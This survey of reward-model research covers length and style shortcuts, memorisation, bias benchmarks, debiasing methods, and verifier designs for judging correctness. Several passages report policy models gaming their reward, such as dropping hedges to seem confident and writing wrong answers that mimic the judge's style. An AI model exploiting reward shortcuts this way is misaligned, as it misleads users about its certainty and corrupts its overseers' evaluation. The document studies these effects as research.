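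On many pairs, a real reward model can use better evidence than length, but length still helps a little when the model can't detect the error. Shortcuts should therefore matter most on questions where the model is least able to detect errors, and an unfamiliar task is likely to contain many of those.

A shortcut changes the score distributions of both correct and incorrect answers. Suppose again that a correct answer scores one point more than an incorrect one, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5 and no question offsets. Now add one point for every long answer:

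| Reward model and answers | AUROC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus for length | 0.92 | 32% |
| Bonus; 80% of correct and 20% of incorrect answers are long | 0.95 | 24% |
| Bonus; half of each group is long | 0.84 | 52% |
| Bonus; 20% of correct and 80% of incorrect answers are long | 0.65 | 81% |

In the second row, the bonus pushes the distributions apart, and the means differ by 1.6 points. In the third, the means are one point apart, and each distribution splits in two, so long incorrect answers score about the same as short correct ones. In the last row, the means are 0.4 points apart. A developer who tested the model on answers like those in the second row would conclude that the bonus improved it. The link between length and correctness in that row is much stronger than in real preference data, but a weaker link would produce the same pattern on a smaller scale.

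### Which shortcuts do reward models learn?

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (July 2026), Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova looked for shortcuts by comparing reward models trained on a given preference pair with reward models that weren't. They used two datasets of conversations between people and chatbots, PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 people, who rated answers from 1 to 100. In the first turn of a conversation, the answers came from a pool of 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs from 770 people, who picked the best of four answers, all from the same language model.

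For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on 25 subsets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. They kept all of one person's pairs together, so the held-out pairs always came from people whose choices were missing from the training data. For every pair they then calculated

memorisation = average probability of the person's choice when the pair was in training − the same average when it was held out.

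If the two averages are 0.9 and 0.4, the reward models have learned that particular pair but not a rule that covers it. Both averages were high for most pairs, and large differences were rare. To find out what kinds of pairs had large differences, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict these numbers from 84 features of the answers, such as length, tone and whether the answer was a refusal, along with information about the users and the conversations. The network explained between 33% and 63% of the variation, depending on the dataset and the quantity being predicted.

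Verhoeven and colleagues' first finding is that the reward models memorised easy pairs. In PRISM, the further apart a person had rated two answers, the better the reward models did on that pair after training on it. On held-out pairs, the rating gap made almost no difference, except at the extremes. An ideal reward model would handle obvious pairs by general rules and memorise only difficult ones. The researchers suggest that training can keep lowering the loss by widening the score gap on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The rating gap was a term in the training loss for PRISM, which may have contributed, but they found a similar pattern in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term.

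The reward models also learned cues specific to each dataset. In PRISM, the strongest cue for memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The input did not include the language models' names, so the reward models must have relied on writing style. They ranked the 21 language models much as people did, with a rank correlation above 0.8. This shortcut fails when the less popular language model wrote the better answer, and the reward models' predictions were considerably worse on held-out pairs of that kind.

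Community Alignment has no such cue, because one language model wrote all the answers. The reward models did much worse there on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. These people wrote English as well as the others and discussed similar topics. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised a trait of this group. But the group may instead have wanted different things from a chatbot, which a reward model trained mostly on other people's choices couldn't predict.

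The third finding, which matters most for unfamiliar tasks, is that the scores track length and compliance. On held-out pairs, the reward models did well when the person had chosen the longer or more complex answer, or the one that did what the user asked. They had to memorise the pairs in which a shorter answer or a refusal won. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs typically had very brief winning answers, sometimes a single word. The reward models had therefore learned the exceptions one by one, and on new pairs they favoured longer answers.

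Some features of the study probably exaggerate these effects. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although held-out accuracy was highest after one and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. They also used a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. When they repeated the experiment on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter version and fewer subsets, the results for individual pairs correlated strongly with the originals and the same features mattered most. This is some evidence that the findings hold for slightly larger models, but little evidence about models with tens of billions of parameters. The results are also associations between features and predictions, and the labels record preference, not correctness.

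### Setting style against substance

Measuring how much style reduces a reward model's accuracy requires answers whose style and correctness vary separately. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides such answers for 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both right and wrong. In code and mathematics the wrong answers were its own mistakes, and in chat the researchers prompted it to insert factual errors. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists.

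RM-Bench compares each of the three versions of the correct answer with each of the three versions of the incorrect one, then sorts the nine comparisons per prompt into three groups. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal comparisons the styles match, and in Hard comparisons the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style would have the same accuracy in all three groups.

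An error can have very little effect on a score. For example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a short, correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

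The best reward model of 2024 on this test, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was 89.0% accurate on Easy comparisons, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its Hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so it usually scored the elaborate wrong answer above the correct one in those subjects. Liu, Yao and colleagues also examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity. Its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers on safety questions, but the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. Having a separate correctness score therefore did not by itself isolate correctness.

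Scores on RM-Bench have risen since then. Wang and colleagues report that the reward models most robust to length and formatting come from a series whose developers curated 26 million preference pairs. But Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, still showed the weakness when Wang and colleagues trained it on older data, the public preference data from the first Skywork series. Its Hard accuracy was 42.4%.

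A reward model can have high Hard accuracy and still be influenced by style. A rule that always picked the shorter, plainer answer would score 100% on Hard comparisons and 0% on Easy ones. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model used as a reward model, showed a mild version of this pattern in the 2024 results, with an accuracy of 57.5% on Easy comparisons and 69.4% on Hard.

### Which biases remain in recent reward models?

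*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026) found that some recent reward models penalise length. The study tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, a reward model that the Allen Institute for AI released with RewardBench 2, and OpenAssistant's older DeBERTa model. The questions came from four benchmarks with known answers: PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong options), BigBench (a varied set of reasoning tasks), GSM8K-MC (a multiple-choice version of GSM8K) and MMLU (57 academic subjects).

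The length test used GSM8K with full written solutions. It paired a correct solution of about 171 words with an incorrect one of about 184, and a language model then expanded the correct one to about 477 words. The first two columns below give the share of questions on which the correct solution scored higher than the incorrect one. The other two columns cover all four benchmarks. The third shows how far accuracy fell when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and the fourth shows how often a reward model favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested, on questions it got right without the suggestion.

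| Reward model | Original correct solution | Padded correct solution | Drop when the correct answer hedges (points) | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
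| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |

DeBERTa has the well-known bias toward long answers. It couldn't tell right from wrong solutions of similar length, but it picked the correct one 84% of the time when that solution was much longer. The four newer models favor shorter answers. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, but it shouldn't make a correct solution score lower than a wrong one.

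On RewardBench 2, the same four models gave longer answers higher scores on average. This doesn't contradict the GSM8K result, because longer answers to varied questions may be better. A single correlation between length and score is therefore not enough to tell whether a reward model has a length bias, or in which direction.

Most of the newer models penalize hedging more heavily. On GSM8K-MC, Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct incorrect one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% of cases, although a wrong answer is surely better with a warning. A language model trained to maximize these scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

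The position of the correct answer also affected scores. When Fein and colleagues listed the options in the question and moved the correct one from last to first, the accuracy of Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B changed by 24 points on grade-school mathematics but by only two on MMLU.

They also tested whether reward models prefer the style of particular language models. They measured how predictable 4,800 answers were to each of ten language models, then subtracted the typical value for the other nine. This removes general predictability, which Clymer and colleagues examined in their perplexity comparison, and leaves what is distinctive about each language model. The correlations with reward averaged only about 0.1, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was unusually predictable to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The test didn't hold quality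 constant, so part of the correlation may reflect better answers, which makes it weaker evidence of bias than the tests with known right answers.

### Do better reward models have fewer biases?

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model is less biased. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models for social stereotypes, a different kind of bias from length or style, by comparing sentences that fit a stereotype with sentences that contradict it. For the 24 models with published scores on the original RewardBench, higher scores correlated with avoiding stereotypes about race (a rank correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender, the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance. Of the 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the reverse.

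A single bias score can hide this pattern. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 looked almost neutral overall, but only because its preference for stereotypes about gender and profession nearly cancelled its preference against those about race and religion. The positive correlations for race and religion came mostly from differences between families of language models. Within a family, a higher benchmark score didn't go with less bias, so a reward model's bias may depend more on the language model it was built from than on how well it does on the benchmark.

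### Removing a bias from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases without retraining. To find the direction for length, they average the hidden representations of padded and of original answers, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p. For each new answer they then remove the part of the hidden representation h that lies along p. Since a score is u · h, the corrected score is

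r′ = u · (h − (p · h)p) = r − (p · h)(u · p).

The correction is large only if the answer lies far along p and the reward model's weights u have a large component in that direction. It loses no information about correctness if p carries only information about length, but if correct and incorrect answers also differ along p, it removes part of that difference too.

The correction for length worked well on GSM8K. Accuracy with the padded solution rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for the Allen Institute model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, while accuracy with the original solution changed by less than a point for all four newer models. The average penalty for hedging fell to less than two points for each of the four. The correction also made a model's choice between direct and hedged answers a better indicator of whether the model had got the question right. Before the correction,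 Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B favoured the direct version 99% of the time on PlausibleQA questions it got right and 87% of the time on those it got wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 74% and 23%.

Removing these biases barely changed accuracy on RewardBench 2. The average for the five models was 70.1% before, 69.3% after removing length or position bias, and 70.1% after removing hedging bias. Fein and colleagues report with high statistical confidence that accuracy fell by no more than five points. That is a wide margin, about the spread of the top five models on the leaderboard, but the largest drop for any single model was 2.3 points. If these biases caused many of the mistakes on RewardBench 2, removing them should have raised accuracy, but it didn't. They may cause few mistakes there, or they may help about as often as they hurt.

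The method failed for agreement with the user. On BigBench, it cut the rate at which Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B accepted wrong suggestions from 30.5% to 17.7%, but it also cut the rate at which the model accepted correct suggestions on questions it had got wrong, from 35.9% to 16.0%. Both behaviors seem to depend on the same direction, so removing it reduces both. In the two reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, completely removing the directions for a model's confidence also removed information about which answers were correct, and a half-strength correction worked better.

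### Repairing the training data

If shortcuts come from the training data, better data ought to prevent them. OffsetBias, a preference dataset from 2024, follows this idea. Its rejected answers have features that often mislead judges, such as greater length, so a model can't rank the pairs correctly by relying on those features. The RM-Bench results include a reward model trained with it, and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, another reward model built on Llama 3, provides a rough comparison:

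| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% | 71.3% | 61.9% | 53.2% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% | 61.3% | 63.2% | 54.8% |

The OffsetBias model was seven points better on Hard comparisons and only two points worse on Easy ones. Almost all of its advantage came from chat, and it was slightly worse in mathematics and code. Its high AUROC on code in the test by Frick and colleagues may also be partly due to a weaker preference for long programs, which would have raised the AUROC even if the model were no better at analyzing the code itself.

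The OffsetBias model also has an unexpected weakness, in that it does not favour a coherent but stereotypical sentence over an irrelevant one. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found this in only three highly ranked reward models, which were also the three that avoided stereotypes most strongly. The other two were InternLM2 models. The result for one of them, InternLM2-7B-Reward, reversed when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, so the weakness may depend on the prompt's wording. There is also no evidence that the OffsetBias data caused it, since the InternLM2 models behaved in the same way.

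Wang and colleagues repaired the data in September 2026 by changing how much each existing pair counts in training. They first trained a reward model in the ordinary way, on about 74,500 Skywork pairs. Then they made many small random changes to its weights, staying close to settings that fit the training data. For each training pair they measured

effect of the pair on a benchmark split = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss).

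If versions of the model that fit a pair unusually well also do unusually well on Hard comparisons, then giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. From these effects the researchers calculated a weight for every pair, aiming to lower the loss on Hard comparisons and raise it on Easy ones, and trained the model again. For about 5% of pairs the calculated weight was negative, and they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The table shows accuracy before and after, averaged over five training runs:

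| RM-Bench questions | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

The gain on Hard comparisons, 14.2 points, almost equals the loss on Easy ones. Some loss was expected, since a model that relied less on style would lose an advantage on Easy comparisons. Normal accuracy fell slightly, and it is the best guide to whether the model got better at recognising errors, because style can't decide those comparisons. The repair removed nearly all of the gap between Easy and Hard in chat but changed nothing in code. With a Normal accuracy of 52% in code, the model could barely tell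 working programs from broken ones in the first place, and reducing the influence of style can't give it that ability.

The worst side effect was a 44-point fall in Easy accuracy on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these requests is a helpful answer, and the incorrect one is a refusal, which is usually much shorter. Wang and colleagues traced most of the fall to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further training experiment. By setting separate targets for each subject, they reduced the overall loss on Easy comparisons to 5.6 points and still gained 10.2 points on Hard ones. But accuracy on RewardBench 2 then fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler version. The targets and the main test both came from RM-Bench, so these gains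 are probably larger than a developer would see on an unrelated task.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports the same trade-off for two existing length corrections, which often improved accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter but reduced it where the better answer was longer. The paper's own method adjusts individual neurons. For length, exclamation marks and overlap, it improved accuracy on pairs where the better answer had less of the misleading feature, while maintaining overall performance. It reduced accuracy on such pairs for a bias concerning paragraphs.

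### When one shortcut replaces another

Weakening one shortcut can also make a language model exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with a penalty for every token in an answer. With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average, as intended. But the language model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, dropped from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the drop. The researchers attribute this to the language model cutting hedges, which shortens answers and also raises their scores, because the reward model favors confident answers. The experiment didn't rule out that shorter answers also left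 less room to work out the facts.

A correction can also look successful because of how researchers measure it. Lamparth and colleagues examined a published method that estimates how scores rise with length across all questions and subtracts that trend. On a set of chat prompts, it cut the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The same difference between pooled and within-question comparisons affects AUROC. For the Allen Institute model, the correction lowered the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers on GSM8K from 71.5% to 67.9%.

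Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair from one that has moved the problem to another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Two language models can respond differently to the same repaired reward model, so the outcome of a repair depends on which one later writes the answers. They recommend testing a repair with at least two language models, on answers that the reward model has actually selected or helped to train, and measuring confidence and agreement with the user as well as length. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough of these results reported to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it.

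## Do reward models of other designs separate answers better?

Some other designs separate answers better, at least in direct comparisons. Models that write out a check of an answer before scoring it have generally picked out correct answers better than models that score it straight away, even on medical and legal exams absent from their training data. Models that score each step of an answer separately have an advantage in mathematics but lose it across a wider range of subjects. But training data can matter more than design. One scoring model trained on two benchmarks did worse on a third than the same network with random weights.

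### Scores read off a language model's own probabilities

An implicit reward model has no separate column of weights for scoring. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without building a reward model first. The score is the amount by which this training raised an answer's probability, on a logarithmic scale:

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

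where π is the language model after training, π_ref is the same model before it, and β is a fixed positive number. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the answer scores 6.9β. The loss is the same Bradley–Terry loss that developers use for ordinary reward models, which this literature calls explicit.

Implicit scores have no arbitrary offset for each question, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, and adding a constant c to every score would multiply them all by e^(c/β). This constraint doesn't make scores comparable between questions, because it fixes the average of e^(r/β) over the original language model's answers at 1 for every question, whether those answers are good or bad. Like centring, it removes real differences in quality along with the offset.

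Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on one preference dataset at a time and tested them on five others (*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*). On familiar data, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, so the two performed about equally well. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. The datasets covered chat, summaries and instructions, but not code or reasoning.

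In 2025, Razin and colleagues proposed an explanation. Suppose a developer trains on one preference pair, with answers y⁺ and y⁻ to a question x, while holding the hidden representations fixed. The explicit score of some other answer y′ to a question x′ then changes in proportion to

h(x′,y′) · [h(x,y⁺) − h(x,y⁻)].

The score rises if the new answer's hidden representation aligns more closely with the preferred answer's than with the rejected one's. Answers that mean the same thing tend to have similar representations, so the training carries over to paraphrases. For an implicit model, the formula has an extra coefficient for each pair of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. The coefficient is positive if the tokens match, but it can be negative if they differ, especially if each was likely in the other's place. Training that raises the score of one way of agreeing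 can therefore lower the score of another.

Razin and colleagues produced this failure in a small experiment. They wrote four answers expressing agreement with a statement and four expressing disagreement, then trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were 2% accurate, far worse than guessing.

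Razin and colleagues found evidence against another possible explanation, which is that an implicit model has to learn the often harder task of writing correct answers in order to recognise them. They tested models on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it couldn't produce a single valid route.

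They also compared the two designs on ordinary datasets, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average pairwise accuracy:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat questions | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
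| Mathematics | New questions from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed, but about ten points better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, which is the kind of unfamiliarity that matters most for judging correctness. This result doesn't contradict the finding by Lin and colleagues, whose datasets were all general preference data and so probably differed more in wording than in subject. Razin and colleagues did not establish the cause of the advantage, and it may not be dependable, because neither design did much better than guessing when trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code.

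### Scoring the whole answer or each step

A standard verifier, trained on correctness labels, scores the whole answer at once. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, and usually takes the lowest step score as the score for the whole answer. Labels for individual steps are meant to teach the model where errors occur.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared outcome and process reward models under the same conditions. It also tested a version of each that writes out its reasoning before scoring, which made four designs, all built on the same language models. For mathematics, the models were trained on solutions from PRM800K, in which people had labelled every step. Process reward models were better overall at identifying correct answers in mathematics, as earlier studies had found.

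This advantage disappeared when they repeated the comparison on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test in 14 subjects. Process reward models were no better than standard verifiers at choosing among answers, and worse at sorting them into correct and incorrect with a cutoff of 0.5. The training questions came from the same benchmark, so step labels failed to help even on familiar subjects.

Long answers are one reason. Suppose a process reward model passes a sound step 98% of the time, makes mistakes on different steps independently, and rejects an answer if any step fails. It accepts a sound five-step answer 90% of the time but a sound 40-step answer only 45% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, under assumptions about how errors on different steps are related, the expected squared error of a process reward model's log score grows at least in proportion to the number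 of steps, whereas a standard verifier's error stays below a limit that doesn't depend on length.

The data support this only in part. Across subjects, Lee and colleagues correlated the average number of steps in an answer with the benefit of using each model's scores. The correlation was −0.61 for process reward models that write out their reasoning, so subjects with longer answers tended to benefit less. For ordinary process reward models, it was −0.06, practically zero.

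Answers that recover from a mistake are another reason. The training labels treat everything after the first wrong step as wrong, but 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark with human labels for each step, contained a wrong step and still reached the right answer. Process reward models did particularly badly on these solutions, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones. Some of these solutions may have corrected their mistake, while others may have reached the right number by luck. A low score for a lucky answer is reasonable, even if the benchmark counts that score as an error.

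The standard verifiers used the reasoning in a solution as well as its final answer. Lee and colleagues tested whether the verifiers' better results came from memorising answers to known questions. They kept the final step of each solution and replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions, and the verifiers' performance dropped sharply.

Developers now train many language models to reason at length, checking and revising their work as they go. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (March 2026) tested process reward models on answers by seven language models. The scores improved the results of mathematical models trained simply to follow instructions, but did not improve those of reasoning models and sometimes made them worse. A strong model has less room to improve, which might explain the lack of benefit but not the harm.

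To find out what the scores depend on, Dontsov and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-Math-PRM with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's hidden representation into many separate features. Of the features they linked to reasoning, 80% responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and unusual characters, rather than mathematical content. This would explain why answers in an unfamiliar format get unreliable scores. But the 80% is a share of features and doesn't measure their influence on the score, so the other 20% could still matter more.

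*ContextPRM* (2025) tries to improve transfer by training a process reward model to judge whether each step follows coherently from the ones before it, because standards of coherence differ less between subjects than standards of correctness do. It reports consistent accuracy gains outside mathematics, including after training on a single subject. The approach is limited because an argument can proceed coherently from a false premise to a false conclusion.

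### Writing out a check before scoring

A generative reward model keeps the unembedding matrix that an ordinary reward model discards, so it can still write text. It reads the question and answer, writes an assessment and ends with a verdict of "Yes" or "No". Its score is

P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

at the position of the verdict, usually averaged over several independently written assessments. An ordinary reward model has to reach its score in a single pass through the network. A generative one can redo a calculation, find a discrepancy and use it in the verdict.

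Lee and colleagues tested four designs, and the generative verifier for whole answers did best overall on MMLU-Pro, with no notable loss in any subject. It also did best on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, although it was trained only on MMLU-Pro questions. Both generative designs did much better than both single-pass designs on MedQA, a medical exam, and LEXam, a legal exam. The medical and legal results use answers from only two language models because the other models' answers were worse than random guesses.

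Writing out the check didn't help process reward models on MMLU-Pro, where the generative version was the weakest of the four. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how they built its training data. They had a language model write step-by-step checks and kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels, which removed many long answers. But loosening this filter and improving the labels kept more of the data without improving the results, so their explanation is unconfirmed.

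Generative scoring takes far longer than single-pass scoring. Lee and colleagues measured 0.0571 seconds per answer for the generative verifier, which wrote ten checks of each answer, about 114 times as long as the 0.0005 seconds for the single-pass verifier.

### From easier problems to harder ones

People can label easy answers more cheaply and reliably than hard ones, so transfer to harder problems is especially important. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics test, the models trained on PRM800K also judged solutions to competition problems from Omni-Math and OlympiadBench. Single-pass process reward models built on the larger of two language models did slightly worse on these problems. The generative verifier for whole answers extended its lead over the generative process reward model. So in this test, scoring the whole answer transferred better to hard problems than scoring each step, despite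 the high quality of the step labels.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, compared the single-pass and generative designs on a related task. Their models, called critics, read a partial solution and predict how likely a particular language model is to reach the right answer from there. A critic is not a reward model for finished answers, but it faces a similar problem of judging reasoning. They trained both designs on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, and measured the average squared error of the predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

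| Test questions | Single-pass critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (familiar) | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The generative critic's advantage was larger on all three unfamiliar sets. However, the critics' prediction errors don't measure how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Both critics had lower errors on AIME than on familiar problems, probably because the language model rarely solves AIME problems, so a low prediction is usually close to the truth.

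In a separate test, Shan and colleagues measured how well the critics ranked possible next passages of a solution. They sampled several passages and estimated the true chance of success after each by having the language model finish the solution many times. With two candidates, the generative critic scored the better one higher 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the single-pass critic and 50% for guessing. With eight candidates, it ranked the best one first 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the single-pass critic and 12.5% for guessing.

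Enlarging the single-pass critic from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters hardly changed its error, while the generative critic's error fell steadily over the same range. Shan and colleagues connect this to a result in complexity theory. Under a widely held assumption, some value functions are too hard for a network of fixed depth to compute in one pass, but a network that writes out intermediate steps can compute them. The theory concerns worst cases and may require impractically long written reasoning, so it makes the experimental finding plausible but doesn't prove that the same limit applies to ordinary mathematics problems. Training a language model with the generative critic took about 2.1 times the resources per iteration of standard reinforcement learning with a single-pass critic.

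### A score from asking who wrote the answer

A language model can also separate correct from incorrect answers without any training as a scorer. Two studies from October 2026 report AUROCs for unusual designs. One of them, *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, uses a strong language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to judge answers by a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The judge reads an answer and estimates the probability that the judge itself wrote it. The paper calls this probability indistinguishability and uses it as the reward for training the weaker model. The prompts for three of the four tasks include an instruction not to assess whether the answer is better in general.

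The table compares the AUROC of this score with that of the same judge when asked directly whether the answer is correct. The last column converts the authorship AUROC into overlap with the bell-curve formula:

| Task | "Did you write this?" | "Is this correct?" | Overlap for the authorship score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 68% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 50% |
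| KodCode (Python programs) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 59% |
| Spider (database queries) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 41% |

These figures pool answers to different questions, but correct answers also tend to score higher than incorrect answers to the same question. Among questions with both correct and incorrect answers, the correct answers had the higher average score for 71% of questions on CommonsenseQA, 83% on GSM8K, 78% on KodCode and 90% on Spider.

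The best preference-trained model in PPE had AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.79, but that doesn't show that asking about authorship is a better design. DeepSeek V4 Flash was 26 to 41 percentage points more accurate than the weaker model on these tasks, so it can easily recognise many of the weaker model's mistakes. Asking directly about correctness worked better than asking about authorship on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, and about equally well on the other two tasks. The authorship score probably works mainly because a strong model's answers are usually correct.

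*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* also tested whether the score depends on content or only on style. Small edits that made a correct answer wrong, such as replacing 796 with 797, lowered the logarithm of the score by 1.2 to 4.3 on average, while adding a heading changed it by only 0.6 to 0.8. On every task, the judge scored the correct version higher in at least 91.5% of comparisons. The mathematics edits left the derivation unchanged, so the final answer contradicted the working, which is easier to spot than a natural mistake. That may be why the judge preferred the correct version 98% of the time on these edits but did less well on the weaker model's real errors.

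Training against the score narrowed the gap between correct and incorrect answers. On Spider, the average score of incorrect answers rose from 0.36–0.40 on the first pass through the questions to 0.47–0.49 on the second, while the average for correct answers stayed near 0.95. The weaker model became more accurate, but it was also learning to write wrong answers that looked more like the judge's own.

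### How much comes from the design, and how much from the data?

Lee and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of design, because all four kinds of model they compared started from the same questions, answers and correctness labels. But the generative models, unlike the single-pass ones, also learned from written checks by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. The whole-answer verifier learned from about 172,000 of these checks. Some of the generative models' advantage may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge.

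The critics provide evidence that a stronger teacher isn't necessary. Shan and colleagues first trained their generative critic on reasoning written by GPT-5, but found that this mainly stabilised the length of its reasoning. GPT-5's own predictions had an average squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the finished critic, which had since been trained on actual outcomes. The generative critic's prompt also included the language model's size and average success rate, and removing these hints raised the error to 0.058. The single-pass critic's error was 0.067, which suggests that the hints account for a little under half of the improvement on familiar problems and that written reasoning accounts for much of the rest.

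Single-pass models need a large and varied training set, even when the training data closely matches the test. Lee and colleagues retrained each design on one MMLU-Pro subject at a time and tested it on the same subject, which left much less training data. The single-pass models became much worse at choosing correct answers, while the generative ones became only slightly worse and in some cases improved. This fits the generative models' advantage in medicine and law, where they can apply what the underlying language model already knows without learning a new scoring rule from many examples.

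The other study from October 2026, *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026), distinguishes unfamiliar answers from unfamiliar tasks. It scored attempts by AI agents, which are language models that complete tasks over many steps by using tools. A fixed text encoder turns each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers, and a small network called Precog-RM combines these lists into a representation of the whole attempt. For each new task, Precog-RM separately averages the representations of a few labelled successes and a few labelled failures, then scores a new attempt by its distance from the two averages. The standard test used four of each per task, so even the results on unfamiliar tasks depend on labels that an ordinary reward model doesn't need.

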